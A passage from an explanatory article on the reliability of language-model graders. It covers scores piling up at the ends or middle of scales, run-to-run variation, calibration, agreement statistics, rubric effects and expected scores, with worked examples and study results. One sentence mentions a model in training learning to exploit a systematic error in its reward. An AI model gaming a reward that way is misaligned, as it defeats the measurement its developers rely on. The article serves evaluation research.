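# The reliability of scores given by language-model graders: extreme scores, stated confidence, and what prompts and context change

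## How a language model grades, and what a reliable score would be

A language-model grader is a large language model prompted to score a piece of work, such as an exam answer, an essay, a proof or the output of another model. Researchers mostly call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and some call the grader an "autograder". People use these graders because expert marking is slow and expensive, while a model can mark thousands of answers overnight and give a written reason for each score. But the scores often cluster at the top and bottom of the scale, they can change when the same answer is graded again, and the model usually reports high confidence whether or not the score is right. Anyone relying on such a score therefore has to check separately whether the grader gives consistent scores, whether those scores are right, and whether its stated confidence drops when it is wrong, since a grader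 that passes one check may fail the others.

### One grading call

Suppose a teacher wants a language model to grade a student's answer to the question "Why does ice float on water?" The student wrote, "Ice is lighter than water because water gets bigger when it freezes." The teacher's prompt contains the question, the answer, a scale from 0 to 3, and a rubric, which is the written criteria for gaining or losing points. Here, an answer earns one point for stating that ice is less dense than water, one for stating that water expands as it freezes, and one for explaining the expansion by the open arrangement of molecules in ice. The teacher could also include a reference answer, which is a sample correct answer for comparison. At the end of the prompt, the teacher asks for reasons, then a score, then the percentage chance that the score is correct.

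In a few lines of text, the model credits the expansion, accepts "lighter" as close enough to "less dense", finds nothing about molecules, and gives a score of 2 with a stated confidence of 95%. A stricter grader would reject "lighter" and give 1. The score depends on a debatable judgment about one word, so 95% looks too high.

A language model writes its whole reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. The score of "2" and the confidence of "95" are both produced this way, and nothing separately measures how secure the grade is. The reasons affect the score because they come before it. Once the model has written that "lighter" is acceptable, a 2 becomes the likely continuation.

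### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The ice example is pointwise grading, in which the model scores one answer on its own. In pairwise grading, the model sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes drawbacks of both methods. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so 100 answers need 100 pointwise scores but make 4,950 pairs. Pointwise scores can miss small differences between two answers, and they tend to shift more than pairwise results when the grading model changes.

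A pairwise verdict also doesn't show how good either answer is, since two bad answers still produce a winner. It can even suggest a difference where pointwise scores show almost none. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times pairwise and 50 times pointwise. The average pointwise scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. In the pairwise comparisons, the models still picked winners, and on some questions the winner changed from run to run almost at random.

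Exam marking is usually pointwise, because a student needs a mark rather than a rank. Benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, use both forms. In the versions re-run in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), the MT-Bench grader scores each answer from 1 to 10, while the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard graders compare each answer with one from a fixed older model.

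Graders also supply training signals. *FairJudge* (2026) lists preference-based alignment, in which a model learns from judgements about which outputs are better, as a main use alongside evaluation. In many training pipelines these judgements come from reward models, which are similar to pointwise graders. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes reward models as scoring each response separately, with the higher score winning. In safety evaluations, a grader may decide whether a reply is toxic or gives dangerous medical advice. The harm from a mistake varies considerably across these uses, from one student receiving a wrong exam mark to a new model learning to exploit a systematic error in its training reward.

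### Origins in 2023

The practice took its present form in 2023, with GPT-4 as the usual grader. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and named three basic formats: pairwise comparison, single-answer grading and grading with a reference solution. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%, a result that did much to gain the method acceptance. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) set out a prompt layout that is still familiar, with a task description, criteria, evaluation steps written by the model, and a form with a blank for a score, typically from 1 to 5. It then averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. On news summaries, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, well above earlier automatic measures but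 far from a perfect 1. Liu and colleagues also warned that a grader that favors machine-written text could reinforce that bias if developers used its scores as a training reward.

### Why the same call can return different scores

The software that picks each token has a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the pick. Suppose that when scoring the ice answer, the model gives 60% probability to "2", 30% to "1" and 10% to "3". At temperature 1, the software picks each score with those probabilities, so about three gradings in ten produce a 1. For another temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.5, the three figures become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the most probable token's share approaches 100%, so software at temperature 0 picks that token every time.

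When a grader writes its reasons before the score, much of the randomness enters while it is writing the reasons. A sampled response that begins "lighter is acceptable here" leads to a different mark from one that begins "lighter is not the same as less dense", and the reasons may have largely determined the score before the model samples the score token.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between repeated verdicts but does not eliminate it. Yagubyan measured the flip rate, the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the majority verdict on the same question. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut it from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Outputs also vary at temperature 0 outside grading. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini at that setting gave different outputs to identical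 prompts about a quarter of the time.

The cause is rounding in computer arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server processes many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the effect is as good as random to the user. The resulting differences are tiny, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change which token is chosen only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*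 found that in reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different answer.

The temperature setting is also disappearing from some of the strongest models. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a library that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. A table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that most of OpenAI's reasoning models also reject such settings. Older guides often advise setting the temperature to 0, which these models don't allow, so measuring how much a grade varies requires running the grader several times.

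### Four ways for a grader to fail

Variation between runs is only one kind of unreliability. Suppose four graders mark the same hundred essays out of 10, and we have expert marks to compare with theirs.

The experts give an essay a 6. The erratic grader gives it a 4, then an 8, then a 6, but its average over many gradings settles on 6. It lacks consistency, which means that a grader's scores agree with each other when it grades the same work again under the same conditions. Averaging several runs largely fixes this problem.

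The word-counting grader gives an essay the same mark every time, and its average over the hundred essays equals the experts' average. But its marks follow length, so a long muddled essay gets 8 and a short excellent one gets 4. Its scores lack validity, meaning they do not match what they are supposed to measure. We assume it correctly reports low confidence, so that this is its only fault. Averaging repeated runs does not help, because every run gives the same wrong mark.

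The harsh grader is also stable and spaces the essays just as the experts do, but it gives every essay a mark two points too low. This fault is called severity, a systematic tendency to score below a reference group. A lenient grader errs in the other direction. Strictly speaking, a mark that is two points too low is not valid either, but it makes sense to keep severity separate from validity because adding two points to every mark fully corrects the harsh grader's scores, and no such correction exists for the word-counter's.

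The overconfident grader matches the experts' mark on 80 essays out of 100, errs too high as often as too low, and gives an essay the same mark every time. In this example, a second expert would do equally well. But the grader writes "99% confident" beside every mark, so it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Researchers have several formulas for calibration, all based on the idea that 80% of the grades held with 80% confidence should be right. If this grader had written "80%" beside every essay, its calibration over the whole set would be perfect, but a teacher still wouldn't know which twenty essays to re-mark. To be useful, confidence has to differ between right and wrong grades as well as being correct on average.

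Real graders have a mix of these faults. A second call is enough to reveal inconsistency. Checking for the other three is more expensive because it requires marks from someone else, usually human experts.

### Measuring agreement

The common statistics for comparing a grader's marks with experts' marks measure different things. Correlation measures whether the two sets of marks rise and fall together. Pearson correlation compares the marks themselves, Spearman correlation compares only their rank order, and both run from −1 to 1. A constant shift changes neither, so the harsh grader, whose marks are two points below the experts' on every essay, would still get a correlation of 1. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, object to Pearson correlation for this reason and use the intraclass correlation, which also counts differences in level.

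For pass/fail decisions the obvious measure is the percentage of answers on which two graders agree. It flatters them when one outcome is common. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90. If each handed out its passes at random, both would pass an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the graders cover:

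κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low here because each grader failed ten answers, but only five were the same. If the goal is to catch bad answers, that is a poor result, and the "90% agreement" figure hides it.

The same correction for chance changes how published figures should be read. Yagubyan's two models preferred the same answer on 76% of questions, a kappa of 0.51. The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts on MT-Bench excludes ties, so random judges would agree half the time. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, agreement fell to 66%, against a random baseline of 33%. The 85% figure is 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the 66% figure is about halfway. Agreement among the experts also fell,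 to 63%, so GPT-4 still agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but that level of agreement is lower than "over 80%" suggests.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which suits pass/fail decisions but is too crude for marks out of 10. Quadratic weighted kappa, often used in essay scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. It can be high even when the grader and the expert never give the same mark. If expert marks are spread evenly from 1 to 10 and the grader is always exactly one point lower, weighted kappa is about 0.94 and plain kappa is slightly below zero, so either figure alone would mislead a reader about that grader.

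Krippendorff's alpha is similar. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and with missing marks, and the user can choose how to measure the distance between two scores. It can also show how well human graders agree with each other. Liu and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.07, barely above chance, among people comparing human-written with machine-written summaries. If a model's grades agree poorly with labels like those, that is little evidence about the quality of the model's grading.

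How far a grader agrees with people depends heavily on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotations on 20 datasets. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 on one set of instruction-following comparisons but fell below zero on a set of safety judgements about conversations. High agreement among models does not show that they agree with people. Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items, and found that each group formed a highly reliable panel but the two panels agreed less well with each other. Bavaresco and colleagues point out that even close agreement with people is limited evidence, because people and models may share a bias, in which case the human marks need checking too.

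## Why scores pile up at the ends of the scale

Researchers use the word "bimodal", or two-peaked, for two different patterns. Suppose a model grades a hundred students' answers to the ice question, once each, and gives 45 zeros, 40 threes and few marks in between. Now suppose it grades one student's answer a hundred times and gives the same counts. The marks across the class may be accurate, because most students may either know the explanation or not. But one answer does not deserve both a 0 and a 3, so the repeated marks show that the grader is inconsistent. Peaks across many answers are harder to interpret, since they can come from the students, the rubric or the grader.

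### Two peaks in a Linux exam

For *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues collected 1,200 responses from second-year computer engineering students, who had 90 minutes to write text commands for tasks such as copying files, changing permissions and stopping programs. Each question was worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points. Three instructors independently marked every response, using a rubric that listed accepted solutions and deductions for common errors. The instructors agreed very closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.948.

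Four models then graded the same responses, once with the instructors' rubric in the prompt and once without. The table shows how many responses scored in the lowest tenth of the scale, nearly all of them exact zeros, and how many scored in the highest tenth, which includes full marks. The last column shows each model's agreement with the instructors, measured by weighted kappa.

| Grader | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth | Both, as share of 1,200 | Weighted kappa |
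|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 334 | 521 | 71% | 0.948 (with each other) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, no rubric | 348 | 406 | 63% | 0.821 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, rubric | 330 | 487 | 68% | 0.886 |
| GLM 5, no rubric | 295 | 361 | 55% | 0.773 |
| GLM 5, rubric | 319 | 425 | 62% | 0.838 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no rubric | 256 | 362 | 52% | 0.796 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, rubric | 239 | 381 | 52% | 0.859 |
| GPT 5.2, no rubric | 183 | 319 | 42% | 0.767 |
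| GPT 5.2, rubric | 223 | 441 | 55% | 0.845 |

Every model produced two peaks, but the instructors put more responses at the two ends than any model did. The instructors' row probably understates the difference, because it seems to show their averaged marks, and averaging pulls scores away from the ends whenever they disagree. Individually, each instructor gave zero or full marks to between 906 and 909 responses, about 76% of the total. The most extreme model, Gemini with the rubric, did so for 779.

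The rubric moved three of the four models' marks further toward the ends of the scale. It moved a net 162 of GPT's marks out of the middle, 88 of GLM's and 63 of Gemini's. These three models then agreed more with the instructors, which suggests that having two peaks is not a defect in itself. The average error also fell for every model, from 0.14–0.18 points per question to 0.10–0.13.

Extreme marks aren't necessarily good in themselves. Claude's agreement rose about as much as Gemini's, but the number of marks it gave at the two ends of the scale barely changed, from 618 to 620. With the rubric, Claude gave about half marks to 181 responses, up from 90 without it, while the instructors gave about half marks to 133. The rubric allowed partial credit for answers that showed understanding despite an error, and Claude seems to have given such credit more often than the instructors did.

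The rubric raised each model's kappa by 0.06 to 0.08, slightly more than the gap of about 0.05 between the best and worst model under either prompt. This supports the paper's conclusion that the rubric mattered more than the choice of model. Two of the paper's other claims do not match its tables. The table shows GPT's exact zeros rising from 172 to 213 with the rubric, and the histogram shows the same rise, but the text reports a drop of 59. With the rubric, GLM agreed with the instructors almost as well on the most complex questions as on the simplest, and Claude agreed least on basic file tasks, but the text reports that agreement fell consistently as questions became more complex.

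The printed prompt for the "no rubric" condition contains the correct answer, although the text says that only the rubric condition supplied it. If the models received the prompts as printed, the experiment measured the effect of adding a rubric to a reference answer and did not test grading without either. Both prompts also told the models to penalize syntax errors and omissions, and to give partial credit only if the answer showed understanding "despite minor errors". Such instructions discourage middle marks with or without a rubric.

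Some of the models' low marks were plainly wrong because the models graded each question without seeing the student's earlier answers. A task could depend on a file that the student had created and named in an earlier task. When Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues read individual responses, they repeatedly found models penalizing an answer because its path or filename differed from the one in the reference solution. An instructor who had read the earlier answer would have given credit.

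### What can empty the middle of the scale

In the Linux exam, the work itself explains most of the pattern. A command usually either works or fails, and instructors who agreed closely with each other gave scores with the same two peaks. Where there are no expert marks, a tester can give the grader work of known middling quality. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made such a set from the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct proofs, drew a target grade between 0 and 7 at random for each, and inserted errors that lowered each one to that grade under the marking scheme. Two annotators graded the resulting 48 solutions. If a grader gives mostly 0s and 7s to a set like this, the quality of the proofs does not explain the extreme scores.

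A rubric can also leave the middle of the scale empty by design. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced olympiad-level benchmarks with a simplified grading scheme for proofs. A correct proof gets 7, an almost correct one 6, a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results 1, and an incorrect or irrelevant one 0. A grader that follows this scheme cannot give a 2, 3, 4 or 5, so its scores fall at or near the ends of the scale, whatever the quality of the proofs.

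Human experts grading the same benchmark could use any whole number from 0 to 7. To compare models with them on 1,000 graded proofs, Luong and colleagues treated expert grades of 4 to 6 as "almost" and grades of 1 to 3 as "partial". They then converted the models' categories back into points, with "almost" worth 6 and "partial" worth 1. Two proofs that experts graded 4 and 3 should therefore get 6 and 1 from the model, which turns a one-point difference into five points. Luong and colleagues calculated that even a grader that always chose the right category would show an average error of 3.9%.

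An average error of 3.9% is only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. At most about 27% of the expert grades can therefore have been between 2 and 5, since each of those adds at least one point of error. So the experts used the middle of the scale fairly little too, although they were free to. Their guidelines described the same four ratings, so it is unclear whether they avoided the middle because of the proofs or because of the guidelines.

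Some evidence suggests that the scheme reduces accuracy when the true grades cover the whole range. Ospanov and colleagues tried three grading prompts, including the one from Luong and colleagues, on their 48 solutions. In single runs, the Luong prompt gave the lowest weighted kappa for all four models tested. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash it was 0.52, against 0.59 and 0.64 with the other prompts. For the other three models, the gaps were no larger than 0.05. This evidence is weak because 48 solutions are few and the prompts differ in more than their scales. When the researchers took the most common grade from sixteen runs, one model did better with the Luong prompt than with one of the other two. A cleaner test would change only the list of permitted grades.

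Another possibility is that the grader decides whether an answer passes before deciding how much credit to give. Once its written reasons include "the path is incorrect", a zero becomes likely even if the rest of the command is right. The Linux prompts could encourage this because they make partial credit depend on a yes-or-no judgment about understanding. The wrongly penalized filenames are consistent with this explanation, but no experiment in that study isolates the effect.

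To check whether a grader is turning partial successes into passes and failures, a tester could collect the answers that experts gave about half marks and see how the grader scored them. If those scores are at the two ends of the scale, it probably is. The tester could then ask the grader for a separate decision on each rubric point and add up the points with ordinary software. In the ice example, the model would decide separately about density, expansion and molecular structure. If more scores then fall in the middle of the scale and are closer to the experts' marks, asking for an overall verdict was causing the extreme scores.

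### Poorly defined middle grades

Full marks and zero are usually easier to define than a 4 out of 10. *RefGrader* (2025), which also deals with olympiad proofs, replaced the 0–7 scale with four levels partly because human graders were more likely to be inconsistent on the longer scale. Even with a marking scheme, the two annotators who graded proofs for Ospanov and colleagues gave the same mark only 58% of the time, although their marks were within a point of each other 85% of the time.

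In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had GLM 5.2 grade the accuracy of 256,634 chatbot responses from 0 to 10. Their rubric reserved 10 for responses in which every verifiable claim was correct. A 6 or 7 allowed a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 meant that the response was fundamentally wrong or fabricated. GLM gave 40% of the responses a 10 and another 16% a 9. About 17% scored from 4 to 6. Over half of those were 4s, which may be partly because GLM tends to pick some numbers more than others.

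The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 score a sample of 2,800 responses without seeing GLM's scores, and weighted the results to represent the whole collection. They grouped the scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). Claude chose the same group as GLM for 91% of the responses GLM scored high and 75% of those it scored low, but only 46% of those it scored in the middle. Claude scored 37% of GLM's middle group high and 17% low.

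One of the middle responses shows why. Asked when China's college entrance exam takes place, a chatbot answered that it is usually on the last weekend of June, then gave the correct dates of June 7 and 8 for two recent years. GLM gave the answer a 5 because it was partly right and partly wrong. The score could reasonably be higher or lower, depending on whether a grader gives more weight to the correct dates or the incorrect general rule. The rubric's definition of a 6 or 7 doesn't make clear whether this error counts as minor.

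The drop to 46% comes partly from the middle group's size and position, not only from vague definitions. The group covers just three scores and has another group on each side, so a one-point change can move a 4 or a 6 out of it. A 10, the most common score, has to fall four points to leave the high group. Since the two models differed by 1.2 points on average, the middle group would have lost more scores than the high group even if every grade had been equally well defined. The figures show where the two models disagree but not which was right, because neither model's scores are a standard of truth.

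Vague middle grades make graders disagree about which work belongs there. They empty the middle only if graders respond to the uncertainty by choosing the nearest clearly described grade, which in many rubrics is at one end. Having two experts independently mark the same middling answers can show whether the definitions are at fault. If the experts disagree widely, the rubric needs clearer middle grades. If they agree and the model still avoids the middle, the fault is more likely to lie with the model or its prompt.

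### Graders that avoid the ends

In other tasks, models' scores cluster in the middle of the scale. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models scored 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10 on a scale from 1 to 6. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of the models' scores and 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1. The typical model gave a matching score to only 3% of the 72 essays that people had scored 5 or 6.

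An average can hide this completely. One of the models, Kimi-K2.6, scored weak essays too high and strong ones too low, but these errors canceled out, so its scores were on average within 0.01 points of the human scores.

The missing top scores partly reflect a difference in how much weight humans and models gave to essay length, and not necessarily a reluctance by the models to give extreme scores. Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model. The essays that most models badly underscored were long, with a median of 674 words against 340 in the whole sample. Rangel and Davalos point out that the models' treatment of length may be closer to the rubric.

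The same pattern appears in scores for drawings, where length cannot explain it. In the clock-drawing test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing a given time. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had several models score 597 such drawings, about 100 at each level, from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock). GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings whose reference score was 0. It gave a 4 to 60 of the drawings whose reference score was 5, and a 5 to only 22 of them.

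A grader cannot score a drawing below 0 or above 5, so any error on a drawing that deserves a 0 or a 5 moves its score toward the center. But if GPT-5 had simply confused 0s with 1s, it should have made the mistake in both directions, and it gave a 0 to only two of the drawings that deserved a 1. An image model trained on human-scored drawings produced scores that closely followed the reference distribution, so the drawings contained enough information to identify the extremes.

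Zhang and colleagues tested whether the medical wording of the prompt made the models cautious. Removing it made GPT-5's scores less accurate and cut its success on the best drawings from 22% to 5%. They also tested whether the models lacked a clear idea of what each score looked like. Adding 30 scored examples, five per level, raised GPT-5's success on the best drawings to 52%, but on the worst ones only from 35% to 41%. Examples also helped most in *MADRAG* (2026), where showing the grader similar essays with their human scores did more to correct the avoidance of extreme scores than splitting the task among several model instances or having them debate.

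Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC*, found the same bunching in practice essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Human scores covered the whole range from 0 to 6, while scores from Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, stayed near the middle. This evidence is weaker because the set contained only 48 essays, and they came from published practice material. Such material probably includes examples of every score level on purpose, which would spread out the human scores.

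Scores can also cluster only at the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), graders gave high scores both to responses people preferred and to responses people rejected, which produced many ties.

The model alone does not determine where scores pile up. GLM-5.2 was among the 18 essay graders that rarely gave scores outside the range from 2 to 4, but it gave perfect 10s to 40% of the chatbot responses in the work of Fradkin and colleagues. The tasks, rubrics and scales all differed, so these two results don't show which difference changed its scoring.

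The Linux exam also looks less like an exception when the models' marks are compared with the instructors' marks. The models' marks had large peaks at the ends of the scale, but the models still gave fewer extreme marks in total than the instructors did. The models also used the ends of the scale less than people did when grading the essays and the clock drawings. A teacher who sees many zeros and full marks and tells the model to be more moderate could therefore make the grading worse.

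### Comparing the histogram with human marks

An evaluator can judge a pile-up by having people mark a sample of the same answers on the same scale and drawing the two histograms side by side. If both have the same peaks, the answers themselves are probably the cause. If the human marks fill the middle of the scale and the model's do not, the next things to check are the grades the rubric allows and the order in which the model makes its decisions. If the people use the ends and the model doesn't, the model is compressing the scale.

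A quicker check compares the standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) uses this comparison to detect compression. In the essays that Rangel and Davalos studied, the typical model's spread was 0.62 times the human spread. But a standard deviation does not describe the shape of the distribution. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of about 3.2, and scores split equally between 2 and 8 have one of 3.0. The two sets have similar standard deviations even though the second has no scores in the middle, so the histogram is still necessary.

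Model and human marks should be compared question by question, because adding questions together hides the peaks at the ends of the scale. In the Linux exam, the instructors gave full marks to almost half of the individual responses, but only about 5% of students received 9 or more out of 10 for the whole exam. A single run of the model is also best compared with a single person's marks, because averaging several people's marks leaves fewer extremes.

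Extreme grades can be so rare that a random sample has too few to test a grader well. Only 10 of the 1,000 student essays had a human score of 6. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by choosing about the same number of drawings at each level. The histogram of such a sample doesn't show how common each grade is in ordinary use, but the model can still be compared fairly with the human markers because both scored the same work.

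A model's scores can have the same distribution as human scores even when many individual scores are wrong. With the rubric, Gemini put 330 responses in the lowest tenth and the instructors put 334 there, but many of these could be different responses. To spread out compressed scores, Rangel and Davalos averaged the three best models' scores and used 100 human-scored essays to set new boundaries between the grades. This brought the share of scores from 2 to 4 down to 80%, much closer to the human 85% than the 97% of the best single model without the correction. But the share of essays with an error of two points or more rose from 6.6% to 10.2%. A table of human marks against model marks reveals such errors because it shows how the model marked the answers that people placed at the top, in the middle or at the bottom.

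## How the model turns a judgement into a number

When a grader reaches the point in its reply where the score belongs, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Most of the probability usually falls on a few plausible tokens, such as "3", "4" and "5". The software then picks one token and discards the other probabilities, which loses some information about the grade.

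Suppose a model scores two essays from 1 to 5. For the first essay, it puts a probability of 0.4 on a 3 and 0.6 on a 4. For the second, it puts 0.6 on a 4 and 0.4 on a 5. Software that always picks the most probable score gives both essays a 4, although the model leaned lower on the first and higher on the second. The expected score preserves that difference. It is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

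expected score = Σ s × p(s) / Σ p(s)

Here, s is each score on the scale and p(s) is its probability. The first essay gets 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.6, and the second gets 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.4. The division changes nothing in this example because the probabilities add up to 1. It matters when the model gives some probability to a token that is not a score, such as "The".

The same method works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no" tokens. A grader that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both write "yes", but their scores under this method are 0.51 and 0.99.

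An expected score doesn't show how the model's probability is spread across the marks. A model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has an expected score of 3, and so does a model that puts all its probability on 3. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to look at the probability of each mark.

### What expected scores improve

The G-EVAL prompt of 2023 already used expected scores to bring a model's marks closer to human ratings. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used them to make a grader's pointwise scores agree with its own pairwise verdicts. They counted how often the two methods conflicted on 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. When Llama-3.1-70B gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the methods conflicted on 23.32% of pairs. TrustJudge asks for a score out of 100 and takes the expected score, which cut the conflicts to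 14.89%. For GPT-4o, they fell from 27.95% to 22.60%.

Both changes contributed. With Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell to 17.08% with expected scores on the 5-point scale and to 17.94% with the 100-point scale alone. A G-EVAL-style average that skips the division in the formula came close to the full method, with 15.77% conflicts.

Some of this improvement comes from breaking ties. Wang and colleagues count a conflict whenever two responses have equal scores but the pairwise comparison picks a winner. Expected scores tie much less often than whole-number scores, and even breaking the ties at random would remove some conflicts. The gain in accuracy was smaller. TrustJudge's score was closer to a human-checked reference than the ordinary score was in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the grader and the scale, where 50% would mean no difference.

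Anyone copying the method should also check the formula, because the printed version applies softmax to the probabilities instead of the logits, which makes the probabilities more even. The two essays above would then get 3.13 and 3.29 instead of 3.6 and 4.4. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, which avoids the problem.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested expected scores on ten sets of paired responses, where the grader should give the higher score to the response that people or GPT-4 preferred. The researchers broke ties between ordinary scores at random. Average accuracy rose from 76% with ordinary scores out of 10 to 80% with expected scores for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4. On other datasets, where the test was correlation with individual ratings, expected scores made almost no difference (0.60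 against 0.61 for Llama, and 0.59 with both kinds of score for Phi-4). Expected scores therefore seem to help mostly by separating responses that would otherwise tie.

Ties were common. On a 1–5 scale, Llama scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so about 42% of pairs tied. On a 1–10 scale, about 27% tied.

Using expected scores lowered Qwen3 14B's average accuracy from 74% to 64%. When it ranked responses from 22 models, its correlation with a ranking by GPT-5-Mini fell from 0.40 to −0.15, while Llama's rose from 0.30 to 0.45. The paper attributes the decline to poorly calibrated output probabilities. Another possible cause, which the paper does not test, is that some models write 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0". Software that reads only the first token would treat a 10 as a 1 and move the best responses to the bottom of the ranking, which would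 fit the negative correlation. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, did not follow the prompt for expected scores at all.

The researchers tried two other ways of getting a finer score. In the first, they asked the model whether the response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. These probabilities ordered pairs about as well as scores out of 10 did, but they were so close to 0 or 1 that they correlated less well with individual ratings. In the second, they used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity at the point where the score would appear. With a probe, Qwen3 14B reached 78% on the paired responses, so its internal activity contained information that its score probabilities did not show. A probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of training examples, which most users of commercial graders don't have.

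### When the probabilities are missing or add little

Only some companies let users see token probabilities, and those that do often show only part of the list. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for a 5-point scale but not for the 101 possible scores on a 0–100 scale. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) faced the same limit with Gemini 2.5 Flash and assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score from 1 to 5 that was missing from the list.

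The software also has to find the token that holds the score. If the grader writes its reasons first, the reply may contain other digits before the score, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* solved this by looking for "Score:" and taking the first digit after it. A manual check of 300 replies found no errors.

Written reasoning causes a deeper problem because it may settle the score before the model reaches it. Suppose that 60% of the model's possible explanations for the ice answer lead to a 2 and 40% lead to a 1. Once the model has written one, it may put 99% of the probability on the matching score. The expected score will then be close to 2 or close to 1, although the average over all the explanations is about 1.6. The probabilities at the score token are accurate given the explanation the model wrote, but they don't account for the others it could have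 written.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) observed this narrowing. The expected score consistently performed better than the most probable score, but after written reasoning the two were often nearly the same. Without the reasoning, the probabilities were more spread out and the results were often better. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) likewise notes that probabilities calculated from the prompt alone may not match the answers a reasoning model gives. A user who wants the model to reason first can recover the spread only by having it grade the answer several times.

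Expected scores may still help a little with reasoning models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, TrustJudge reduced conflicts from 58.75% to 49.28% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B had conflicts on only 29.73% of pairs without correction, so choosing a different grader mattered much more than changing how the software read the score.

### The same answers on thirteen scales

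Expected scores correct for what happens when the software picks a number. The choice of numbers on offer also affects the grade. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on thirteen scales, changing only the lowest and highest permitted scores in the prompt. The prompt asked for a single number without an explanation and did not describe what any score meant. To compare the results, the researchers converted every score to a 0–100 range:

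normalized score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100

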